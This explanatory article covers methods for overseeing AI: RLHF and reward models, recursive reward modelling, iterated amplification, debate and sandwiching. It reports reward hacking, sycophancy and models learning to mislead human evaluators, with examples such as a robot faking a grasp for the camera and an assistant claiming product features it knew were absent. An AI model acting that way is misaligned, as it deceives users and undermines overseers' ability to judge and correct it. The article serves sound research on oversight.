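# Recursive reward modelling and sandwiching as methods for overseeing AI

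## Reward modelling and the limits of human evaluation

Recursive reward modelling and sandwiching are two lines of research on how people can supervise an AI system whose work they cannot judge well. Both start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI systems using people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use RLHF because most useful tasks have no built-in score. A chess program wins or loses, and code passes or fails its tests, but no formula measures whether a summary is faithful or advice is sound. People can often judge these qualities, and RLHF turns their judgements into a score that the system is trained to increase.

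### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without giving them the game score. They used a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is, and then used to score outputs during training. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. Software picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a contractor marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Supervised learning fitted the reward model, a neural network, to all the judgements collected so far.

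The reward model saves human time. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment; the reward model scored the rest. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. Making those judgements took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The method is the same for language models, except that people compare written responses.

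To get from verdicts to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning; a two-point gap makes it 88%. Chess ratings work the same way. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice, so in the 73% case it is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes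 even when one clip is plainly better. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

### What the reward inherits from the evaluators

This procedure fits the reward model to the raters' choices, whether or not the outputs they chose are good. Raters' random errors mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but shared errors do not. Suppose raters prefer a pleasing wrong answer to a correct one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. OpenAI acknowledged at the outset that the method can do no better than the evaluator's sense of which behaviour looks right, and that an evaluator with a poor grasp of the task may give less useful feedback.

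This limits what the system aims at, but the system can still be very skilled. Some of the Atari agents played better than people. The method only requires a person to recognise the desired behaviour, and someone who could never program a backflip can recognise one.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, usually to maximise predicted reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each response y with a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r(y)), where r(y) is the predicted reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher reward. This can turn the raters' three-to-two preference for the wrong answer in the last example into a nearly fixed habit. If the starting model gives that answer 20% of the time and the correct one otherwise, the share of wrong answers rises to 27% at β = 1,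 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's own responses, the behaviour correlates positively with exp(β × r). They studied sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. For each test question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they chose the highest-scoring of N sampled responses, increasing N made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

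The strength of a preference counts as well as its direction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreement and correction equals the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer it to nine of them by 55 to 45, but choose it over the tenth only one time in ten. The log-odds are about +0.2 for each of the nine and −2.2 for the tenth, so the corrections receive a slightly higher average reward. This is some reason to think that a modest number of confident, well-informed verdicts can be worth the effort of collecting them.

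Sycophancy has also appeared in a deployed product. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it praised a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links such behaviour to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident relative to being accurate.

The problem is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a clear case from Atari games. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it, and the predicted score climbed while the real game score collapsed. The paper proposes collecting feedback throughout training, so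 that the user can spot the exploit and mark it down.

That remedy depends on the user spotting the loophole. OpenAI reported a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators could not see the difference, so more feedback of the same kind would have reinforced the behaviour. The developers had to fix the evaluation itself by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

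Theoretical results suggest that a reward immune to all these problems is unlikely. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews a theorem that two reward functions are "unhackable" across all possible randomised policies only if one of them is constant, and so ranks no policy above another. The review also lists findings that more capable agents often reach higher proxy reward and lower true reward than weaker ones, and that larger reward models hold up better under optimisation. A larger reward model can fit the verdicts it is trained on more closely, but this does not correct errors in the verdicts themselves.

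### Outcomes that people cannot judge directly

How much this matters depends on how often people misjudge. Leike and colleagues give several reasons why evaluators may be unable to assess an outcome directly:

- The domain may be extremely technical, like the machine code that a processor runs.
- It may be highly complex, like a corporate computer network or a folded protein.
- It may be very high-dimensional, like the internal activations of a neural network, which consist of long lists of numbers.
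- The effects may come late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

They add that people may be unfamiliar with a domain. An expert can read machine code that a layperson cannot, and more time helps with a complex network, but when effects are delayed, the facts needed to judge them do not exist yet.

Delay is the easiest of these to study on a small scale. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings given straight after the conversation, before the customer had found out whether the product met the stated requirement. A language model simulated the raters during training. As training went on, satisfaction rose and the real value to the customer fell. The researchers then tested this result with 200 human participants. People rated this assistant 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 once they learned what they had bought, and the regret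 rate was 64%. A second assistant, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, with a regret rate of 23%. The initial ratings were almost identical, so nobody could have used them to tell which assistant gave better advice.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how such training changes an assistant's statements. After RLHF, the rate at which a small model claimed that a product had the desired feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when it had no information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its data showed that the product lacked the feature. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that the training had mainly made it less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. The experiments used small models, trained to satisfy an artificial judge in a setting designed to make pleasing and informing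 conflict. The results show that such training can have this effect, but they are weak evidence of how often commercial systems behave this way.

### An experiment with human evaluators, and its correction

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for a while the best-known evidence from real people. It compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 recruits, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not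 know which version of the model they were evaluating.

The reading task used two reward models, one fitted to judgements of that task and one to general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming the reward was a pass on the two simplest tests, an automatic stand-in for the way evaluators had checked programs in a pilot. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. Evaluators nevertheless approved their outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, and misjudged them more often:

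| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgement is worse than random guessing. Most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the setting, did worse when judging the model after RLHF than before it.

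The paper's claim that ordinary RLHF does this without anyone intending it has not held up well. In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code for the reading task never gave the reward model the story that the question was about, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received the story cut so short that some 86–88% of examples no longer contained the answer. When they supplied the full story to both, switched to a newer model and made a few smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

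Chandna and colleagues reran only that one setting and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off. Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real evaluators often cannot check long sources either. That reply has some merit, because the concern here is with evaluators who lack access to the deciding facts. But when Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-story conditions and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. The evaluators' error rates are still a fair measurement of how people fared against those particular models, but they are weak evidence about what a competently built RLHF pipeline produces. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general incentive, which they say has already appeared in deployed systems trained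 on user feedback.

People also have difficulty judging AI answers outside that training setup. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which half of the AI's answers were wrong. It measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were incorrect, which would be 50% if participants accepted answers at random. Participants who read points both for and against an answer did best, but 40.9% of the answers they accepted were still wrong. The rate was much higher among participants who read only explanations in the answer's favour.

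### Scalable oversight

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that once models have expertise their supervisors lack, people may be unable to tell whether an action is safe and correct, however many actions they inspect. Hiring experts extends human evaluation only as far as the best available expert can judge.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision that stays reliable when the AI outperforms its supervisors at the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) count labels, reward signals and critiques as such supervision, and expect success to involve extracting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models. Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from an ideal in which the overseer knows everything the AI "knew" when it produced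 an output and always judges correctly whether to endorse it. The working goal is to come close to that ideal for one output at a time, with the AI helping to make its reasons understandable.

Recursive reward modelling is a training method that keeps the loop of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning, but uses agents trained earlier to help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. Sandwiching tests oversight by having non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and having experts check afterwards how well the non-experts did. A sandwiching experiment need not involve recursion or even training. Bowman and colleagues list recursive reward modelling as one of several techniques that such an experiment could test, alongside debate between AI systems and plain conversation with a chatbot.

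## How recursive reward modelling works

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018 for tasks whose results people cannot evaluate alone. It changes only how the user judges results, so it needs no new learning algorithm.

### The procedure

The user first trains an agent, A1, by judging its outputs unaided. A1 then helps the user judge the outputs of a second agent, A2, while A2 is in training. A2 in turn helps with A3, and so on, with A(k−1) always serving as the assistant for A(k). In pseudocode:

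```
for k = 1, 2, ..., n:
    repeat until A[k] performs well enough:
        A[k] produces a batch of outputs
        for each output in a small sample of the batch:
            if k = 1:  the user judges the output unaided
            if k > 1:  A[k-1] reports on the output, and
                       the user judges it with that report in hand
        fit reward model R[k] to all the judgements so far
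        R[k] scores the whole batch
        reinforcement learning adjusts A[k] to earn higher scores
```

Each pass through the outer loop is one level. Leike and colleagues list several forms that the assistant's help can take:

- supplying relevant background information
- summarising large quantities of data
- interpreting the internals of A(k), meaning the computations inside its neural network
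- solving sub-problems that the user has carved off

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, show exactly where the assistants enter. In their notation the reward at step i is

R_i = M(S_i | D_1, …, D_(i−1))

Here M is the reward model, S_i is the current state of the agent's environment, and the Ds are the pieces of feedback collected so far. A process G produces each piece of feedback from the agent's past behaviour and from the person's preferences, which nobody observes directly. Recursion changes only G, which is a person in plain reward modelling and a person together with the agents trained earlier in the recursive version. A(k) therefore learns what the user wants from it only through judgements that A(k−1) has influenced.

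A(k−1)'s task is to help evaluate A(k), not to do a smaller version of A(k)'s job, so the user has to know what A(k) will do before training A(k−1). Leike, who then led DeepMind's agent alignment team, explained this planning in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), using the example of an agent that designs computer chips and outputs a plan too complicated for even a chip designer to understand. The user can still say what matters in a chip, such as its speed and how hot it runs. Each of these becomes an evaluation sub-task with its own assistant, which might produce a benchmark result or a document on the chip's thermal properties. If the user cannot judge the thermal document either, they split its evaluation in the same way, and continue until a person can judge every piece directly. Training then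 starts with the lowest assistants and works upwards.

The sequence A1, A2, A3 is therefore usually one path through a tree. Leike guessed that a recursion depth of three or five would cover many tasks. If every evaluation has three parts, a tree with five levels contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. Consulting all of them about every output would be too slow, so the reward model learns to predict what the people and agents in the tree would conclude, and the main agent trains on those predictions.

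The tree has to end in tasks that people can judge, which may not be possible for some subjects. Leike thought moral philosophy was a likely example. A user can check whether a book on the subject is novel, but Leike did not know how anyone would evaluate whether it had moved the reader's values in the right direction.

Training the levels one after another is easiest to understand, but Leike and colleagues thought that training them jointly might make more sense in practice. An assistant that learned from early, clumsy outputs may fail on the very different outputs of a later, better agent, and joint training lets it practise on the agent's current work. The agents can also share parameters, or be copies of one model in different roles. But if one model both produces outputs and helps to judge them, training can settle into a state where the model slants the judgements and is rewarded for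 it. The user can guard against this by sometimes judging without help, or by using an older copy of the model as the assistant.

At the end of 2019 Leike described the recursive part as "only in the idea stage". Testing it required a task that was too hard for people to evaluate directly but easy enough for the AI systems of the time, and few tasks were both. Researchers could have created the situation artificially. For example, an assistant could colour the threatened squares on a chessboard to help an amateur see more quickly whether a position is checkmate. Leike doubted that this was worth building, because chess programs already played well and he thought simpler experiments could show how well training works when a user occasionally makes mistakes.

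### Dividing the evaluation

Recursive reward modelling divides the evaluation of a task, but not necessarily the task itself. *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where an anonymous commenter confused the two. The commenter described an agent that solves 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by splitting it into 1 + 2, 3 + 4 and the sum of the two results. Leike replied that this sounded like a different method, which the paper calls imitating expert reasoning. In that method, a model learns to break up a question and combine the partial answers as an expert would. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can reach its answer in any way that works, and only the evaluation is split up.

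Leike's own example was a plan. (His reply numbered the agents the other way round; the numbering here follows the paper.) A2 proposes a plan x, and A1 names the plan's largest weakness, y. The user decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan in that light. Suppose the verdict is simply pass or fail, and let φ(x, y) mean "plan x passes once the user has considered y". A2 earns its reward if the plan passes and A1 earns its reward if the plan fails. A2 can be sure of winning only if

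∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that some plan passes whatever weakness A1 raises. An unaided user checks only ∃x φ(x), that some plan looks acceptable. The second condition is much easier to meet with a bad plan, because the plan only has to hide its faults from one person. Each further level adds another quantifier, so that a third agent could, for example, answer the objections.

Leaving the task whole lets the agent find solutions that no person would have suggested. Leike and colleagues mention move 37 from a match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game around. An agent that had to copy human reasoning step by step would be less likely to find such a move. This freedom also means the user may have little idea how the agent reached its result. Users can give feedback on an agent's reasoning as well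 as its outputs, but the method does not require this, and it is hard to do when the agent's internals are difficult to interpret.

### A novel, a research paper and a company

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it directly, a user would have to read every novel to the end. An assistant instead gives the user summaries of the plot and character development, a check of spelling and grammar, and an assessment of how the prose flows.

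The paper gives no figures, but we can use plausible ones to estimate how much time this could save. If a novel has 100,000 words, the assistant's reports on it come to 2,000 words, and the user reads 250 words a minute, the novel takes 400 minutes to read and the reports take 8. The simulated robot that learned a backflip needed about 900 human judgements, so 1,000 comparisons between pairs of novels would be a modest number for a much harder skill. Judging those 2,000 novels unaided would take about 13,300 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, while judging them from the reports would take about 270 hours, or less than seven weeks.

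These figures leave out the time needed to train the assistant. The assistant also learns through reward modelling, so someone has to judge whether its plot summaries are accurate, and the obvious way to do that is to read the novel. If the user compares 1,000 pairs of summaries, each pair about a different novel, the reading alone takes some 6,700 hours, which cancels about half the time saved. Leike and colleagues call each of the assistant's tasks strictly simpler than writing a novel, since each concerns one aspect of the book and produces much less text. That seems right for writing a summary, but checking one still requires knowing the book.

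Adding another level of assistance reduces the human time needed. Suppose the novel has 40 chapters of 2,500 words, and a first assistant summarizes each chapter in 100 words. A person can read a chapter and two competing summaries of it in about 11 minutes, so 1,000 comparisons take 180 hours. A second assistant turns the 40 chapter summaries into a 500-word plot summary. To compare two plot summaries, the user reads them and the chapter summaries, a total of 5,000 words. This takes 20 minutes, so 1,000 comparisons take about 330 hours. Adding the 270 hours for judging the novels brings the total to about 780. If the other three kinds of report each take as long to train as the plot summary, about 510 hours for both assistants, the total rises to about 2,300 hours, roughly a sixth of the original 13,300.

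This arrangement saves effort because the user never has to read a whole novel, but that is also the main reason to worry. The user's verdict on a plot summary is only as good as the chapter summaries it is based on, and the 2018 paper leaves open whether mistakes in those summaries grow from one level to the next. A quality that none of the reports covers also goes unrewarded, however much readers would care about it.

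Another of the paper's examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its assistant reviews whether the agent ran the experiments correctly, whether the agent's paper reports the results accurately, and whether that paper is clear, interesting and new. Leike and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which researchers assess work that took far more effort to produce. Like the method as a whole, the example assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

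A user can check the assistant's work more easily on some items of the reviewer's list than on others. If the assistant reports that a number in the paper does not match the experiment's log, the user can look at the log. If it reports that a finding is new, the user cannot easily confirm that no earlier paper contains it. Training an assistant to judge novelty would probably require another assistant to search for the closest earlier work. Whether a result is interesting depends partly on what the user values, so assistants can inform that judgement but cannot settle it.

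Leike and colleagues also compare the method to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people who report to them and adjust their salaries. Other teams help with these evaluations. Senior managers evaluate the managers below them by how well their teams perform, and so on up to the chief executive. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and gives instructions to the chief executive. If everyone is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even quickly evaluate. As the hierarchy grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluating and leaves more of the detail to systems they have come to trust.

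Company employees sometimes slant reports to please a superior. Developers have more control over an assistant, because they can reward it for helping the user judge accurately, whether or not the judgement favours the agent being evaluated. But in practice the reward depends on how helpful a person thinks the report was. An assistant could therefore learn to write persuasive reports that are wrong, for the same reason that chatbots learn to agree with their users' mistakes.

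### Iterated amplification

Recursive reward modelling closely resembles iterated amplification, a training method for questions that a person can neither answer nor judge alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described it a month before the DeepMind paper appeared. A person, H, faces a hard question and asks a subquestion that would help. A copy of X, the agent being trained, answers it. After several rounds, H combines the partial answers into an answer to the original question. H and the copies of X form a team, written Amplify^H(X). Supervised learning then trains X to give the team's answer without going through the subquestions. At the start X answers at random and H does all the useful work, but as X improves, the team produces better answers for X to imitate.

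Christiano and his co-authors tested this on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the agent received a shuffling rule for up to 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. This can be split up by asking where the item goes after half the shuffles, then asking the same question again from its new position. A hand-written program took the place of the human. The agent learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The result shows that such a loop can be stable and efficient without correct answers to the hard questions. Because a program did the splitting, the result is not evidence that people can split up realistic problems, as the paper acknowledges.

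In these experiments the human's stand-in divided the question and produced an answer for X to copy, whereas in recursive reward modelling the user divides the evaluation and produces a judgement, which a reward model learns to predict. This affects how far an agent can get in one round. In the puzzles, X was always less accurate than the team it imitated, so it could improve only while the team did better than a single copy of X. An agent that learns from judgements can produce something its assisted user could never have made, as long as the user recognises that it is better. The user also does not have to know which of the agent's many actions led to a good result, because the agent learns this through reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues described imitating expert reasoning as aiming for agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might not be economically competitive.

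Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of supervised or imitation learning. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications of amplification would learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X), a person helped by copies of the model X, and train X to maximise it. In their main real-world example, a person has to decide which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Copies of X help by comparing the designs' usefulness and costs and looking for risks, and each of these tasks is split further. Using the person's verdicts to train an agent that designs transit systems would be recursive reward modelling.

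### What was new in 2018

In the comments on Vika's post, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, asked whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's research programme. If so, he was glad that the programme would get more resources but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no separate approach to offer. Leike was not entirely sure. While developing the idea, his team had understood amplification to mean what they later called imitating expert reasoning, which seemed quite different. He now understood amplification as a broad framework that included recursive reward modelling, debate and even AlphaGo, and it was not obvious to him what it excluded.

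Christiano replied by defining iterated amplification as alternating between two steps. An amplification step makes an agent more capable, usually by having copies of it work on separate pieces of a task. A distillation step uses the resulting strong but inefficient system to train an efficient new agent. The hope is that both steps preserve the agent's alignment with what people want, and that the amplified system is always capable enough to supervise the agent it trains. Recursive reward modelling fits this description because the user and the assistants form the amplified system, and reward modelling is the distillation step. Christiano believed DeepMind had arrived at the approach "mostly independently".

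Dai noted that an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modelling recursively, and wondered whether the DeepMind team had read it. Nobody in the thread answered him directly. Christiano had described a scheme by 2017 in which a person consults many copies of one agent to supply the reward for its more capable successor, so the recursion was not new in November 2018. The paper added a more concrete account of how assistants could help with evaluation, along with worked examples and a long list of what might go wrong. It also concentrated on agents that take many actions in the world. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike named this focus as one of the big differences from work at OpenAI and the research organisation Ought, which centred on answering questions.

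Dai also questioned whether users would remain reliable judges. People judge reliably only in situations somewhat like those they know, and a very capable AI might change a user's surroundings so much that their judgement could no longer be trusted. Leike agreed that the problem was important, but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which was about aligning one agent with one user. Dai thought this was an unnatural place to draw the line, because it is hard to define alignment with a user whose judgement is itself unreliable in places. Dai's argument seems stronger in the case of recursive reward modelling. Assistants can show users facts they would have missed, but the method still judges success only by what users conclude from those facts.

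### Debate

Debate also uses AI systems to help a person judge, but has them compete. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and that agent wins.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument out of an enormous tree of possible ones. If both agents choose their best arguments, that line is evidence about the whole tree, as one game between strong Go players is evidence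 about which opening moves were good. The method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

| | Recursive reward modelling | Iterated amplification, as tested in 2018 | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's part | Judges an output with an assistant's help | Splits a question and combines the answers (a program did this in the tests) | Picks the winner |
| The helper | An agent trained earlier or jointly | Copies of the agent in training | An opponent of similar strength |
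| What trains the helper | The user's judgement of its help | The team's answers | Winning and losing |
| How the main agent learns | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning against a copy of itself |

Leike acknowledged that his example of the plan and its weakness resembled a debate. He added that in recursive reward modelling the verdict need not be pass or fail, the human is more closely involved, and the help can take forms other than text.

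A debate produces one verdict, and an agent can gain only if its opponent loses. In recursive reward modelling, the user can judge the assistance separately from the output, so an assistant can earn a high reward for an accurate summary of an excellent novel. This suits tasks where the user needs information more than objections. However, it lacks the incentive that debaters have to expose misleading statements, unless the developers train another assistant to look for errors in the summary.

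A debate also needs evenly matched agents, because a much stronger agent may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. Training a model against a copy of itself keeps the two evenly matched. Recursive reward modelling instead uses an earlier and generally less capable agent to help judge a later one, so it depends on the earlier agent's task being easier than the later one's.

In theory, the methods can solve a similar range of problems. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a simple, fast algorithm and found that perfectly played debates could solve the problems in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE has two standard descriptions, one based on two-player games, which corresponds to debate, and one based on recursion, which corresponds to amplification. Each level of recursive reward modelling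 adds one quantifier, as each extra statement does in debate. Christiano cautioned in the forum thread that the analogy is loose, because training does not find the best action at each step. He also wrote in 2018 that he and Irving expected debate and iterated amplification either both to work or both to fail. Research on the incentives in debate was still under way in late 2026, when *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* set out to analyse how superintelligent debaters would behave.

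Irving and colleagues saw one advantage of debate over amplification: the human does not have to think of the right subquestions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two. A debate needs only two steps, because one agent names a destination and the other wins if it can name a better one. Amplification that relies on human subquestions has to keep halving the list, which takes about ten rounds. In recursive reward modelling, whether the user has to think of the right questions depends on who chooses what the assistant examines. A user who assigns the sub-tasks will learn only about the aspects they thought to ask about. If the assistant can raise the most serious weakness it finds, as in Leike's example, it may identify a problem the user had not considered.

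## Whether evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it

Recursive reward modelling assumes, in the words of Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or it can have a formal meaning from the theory of computation. If the assumption holds, each assistant's task is simpler than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate, so the recursion eventually reaches work that a person can judge without help.

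Evaluating work can be easier than producing it even when nobody has time to do the evaluation. If a project takes 1,000 hours and checking it takes 500, a user with one free afternoon still can't check it. Suppose that checking any piece of work takes a fixed fraction of the time needed to produce it, and that this also applies to checking a check. With three levels of recursion, the user's share of a 1,000-hour project falls to one hour if the fraction is a tenth. Getting it down to about an hour takes five levels if the fraction is a quarter, and ten if it is a half. For a project of this size, Leike's guess that three to five levels would often suffice therefore requires checking to take roughly between a tenth and a quarter of the time that doing the work takes.

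### Yes-or-no questions

Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption fails for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If a user asks an agent whether a company's accounts contain fraud and the agent answers only "yes", the user has to go through the accounts to check the answer. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation too, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. If the agent points to three invoices from a supplier that does not exist, the user can check those invoices.

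The remedy works less well when the answer is "no". An honest agent that found no fraud can list the places it searched, but the user still cannot tell whether it missed something. Many safety questions have the same problem. For example, "this program has no back door" is a claim about everything the program might do, so no single piece of evidence can prove it.

An agent may also know the right answer without being able to explain it. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, illustrates this with prime numbers. In a debate, an opponent can refute the claim that a large number is prime by finding a divisor, but this may be extremely hard. Statistical tests can show whether a number is prime without finding a divisor, and Leike thought a user who understood such a test could accept its result as evidence. He found it harder to deal with an agent that has only a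 reliable "intuition" that a number is prime and writes code that depends on the number being prime. The assistant can point out the missing evidence, and the user then rejects the code whether or not the agent was right. This protects the user, but they may have to settle for slower code or do the work themselves.

### The analogy with NP

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets bigger. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one.

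Leike and colleagues use the example of the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip on a map of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 100 towns means confirming that each town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next. Finding a trip is much harder. Even 20 towns can be ordered into about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. A faster method than trying them all takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n towns, which is roughly 400 million for 20 towns but 10³⁴ for 100. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

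Plain reward modelling resembles the problem of showing that ∃x φ(x) is true, where x is a trip and φ(x) means "x is a valid round trip". The agent looks for an x that satisfies φ(x), and the user checks it.

Now suppose the user wants the shortest round trip. Without help, the user would have to compare the proposed trip with every other trip. If an assistant searches for a shorter trip y, the user only has to check that y is valid and compare two lengths. This task has the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) means "x is a valid trip, and y is not a valid trip shorter than x". Leike's example of a plan and its largest weakness has the same form.

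A third agent adds another quantifier. Suppose a planner has to design a network of 100 roads in which a round trip remains possible after any ten of them close. A3 proposes a network x, A2 chooses ten roads y to close, and A1 looks for a round trip z that avoids them. The task has the form ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z). There are about 17 trillion ways to close ten roads out of 100, but the user only has to check one trip against one set of closures.

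In complexity theory, the polynomial hierarchy consists of problems with a fixed number of such alternations, proposals of limited length and a polynomial-time check. Leike and colleagues argue from the analogy that evaluation can be assumed to be easier for many relevant problems, since most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. They also suggest that the method could cover a wide range of tasks, since mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) acknowledged that some computable problems lie outside the hierarchy and thought it very plausible that many real tasks do too.

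### Where the analogy breaks down

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. One way would be to show that, for some problem in NP, the smallest circuits of simple logic gates that solve it grow faster than any polynomial in the input size n. Researchers are still far from this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the known lower bounds for problems of this kind were only linear until November 2026, when a paper by an unreleased OpenAI model proved a bound that grows as n times a power of log n, which is still slower than n².

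Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one for most tasks. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The proof would show that some of these problems are hard to solve, but not how many of the tasks people care about have easily checked solutions.

For other problems, producing a solution can be easier than evaluating it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a fast way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. In both cases, the user can ask for something easier to check, such as a program so simple that it obviously stops, or the two primes as well as their product. This works as long as the user notices when they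 can't evaluate an answer, but it does not help if they overlook something and believe they have understood the answer.

The theory of NP also concerns worst cases. If P and NP differ, no method solves every Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly, but simple methods usually find a round trip on a random map with plenty of roads. On such maps, producing a solution may take little more work than checking one. The assumption behind recursive reward modelling concerns the tasks people actually set, and worst-case results provide little evidence about those.

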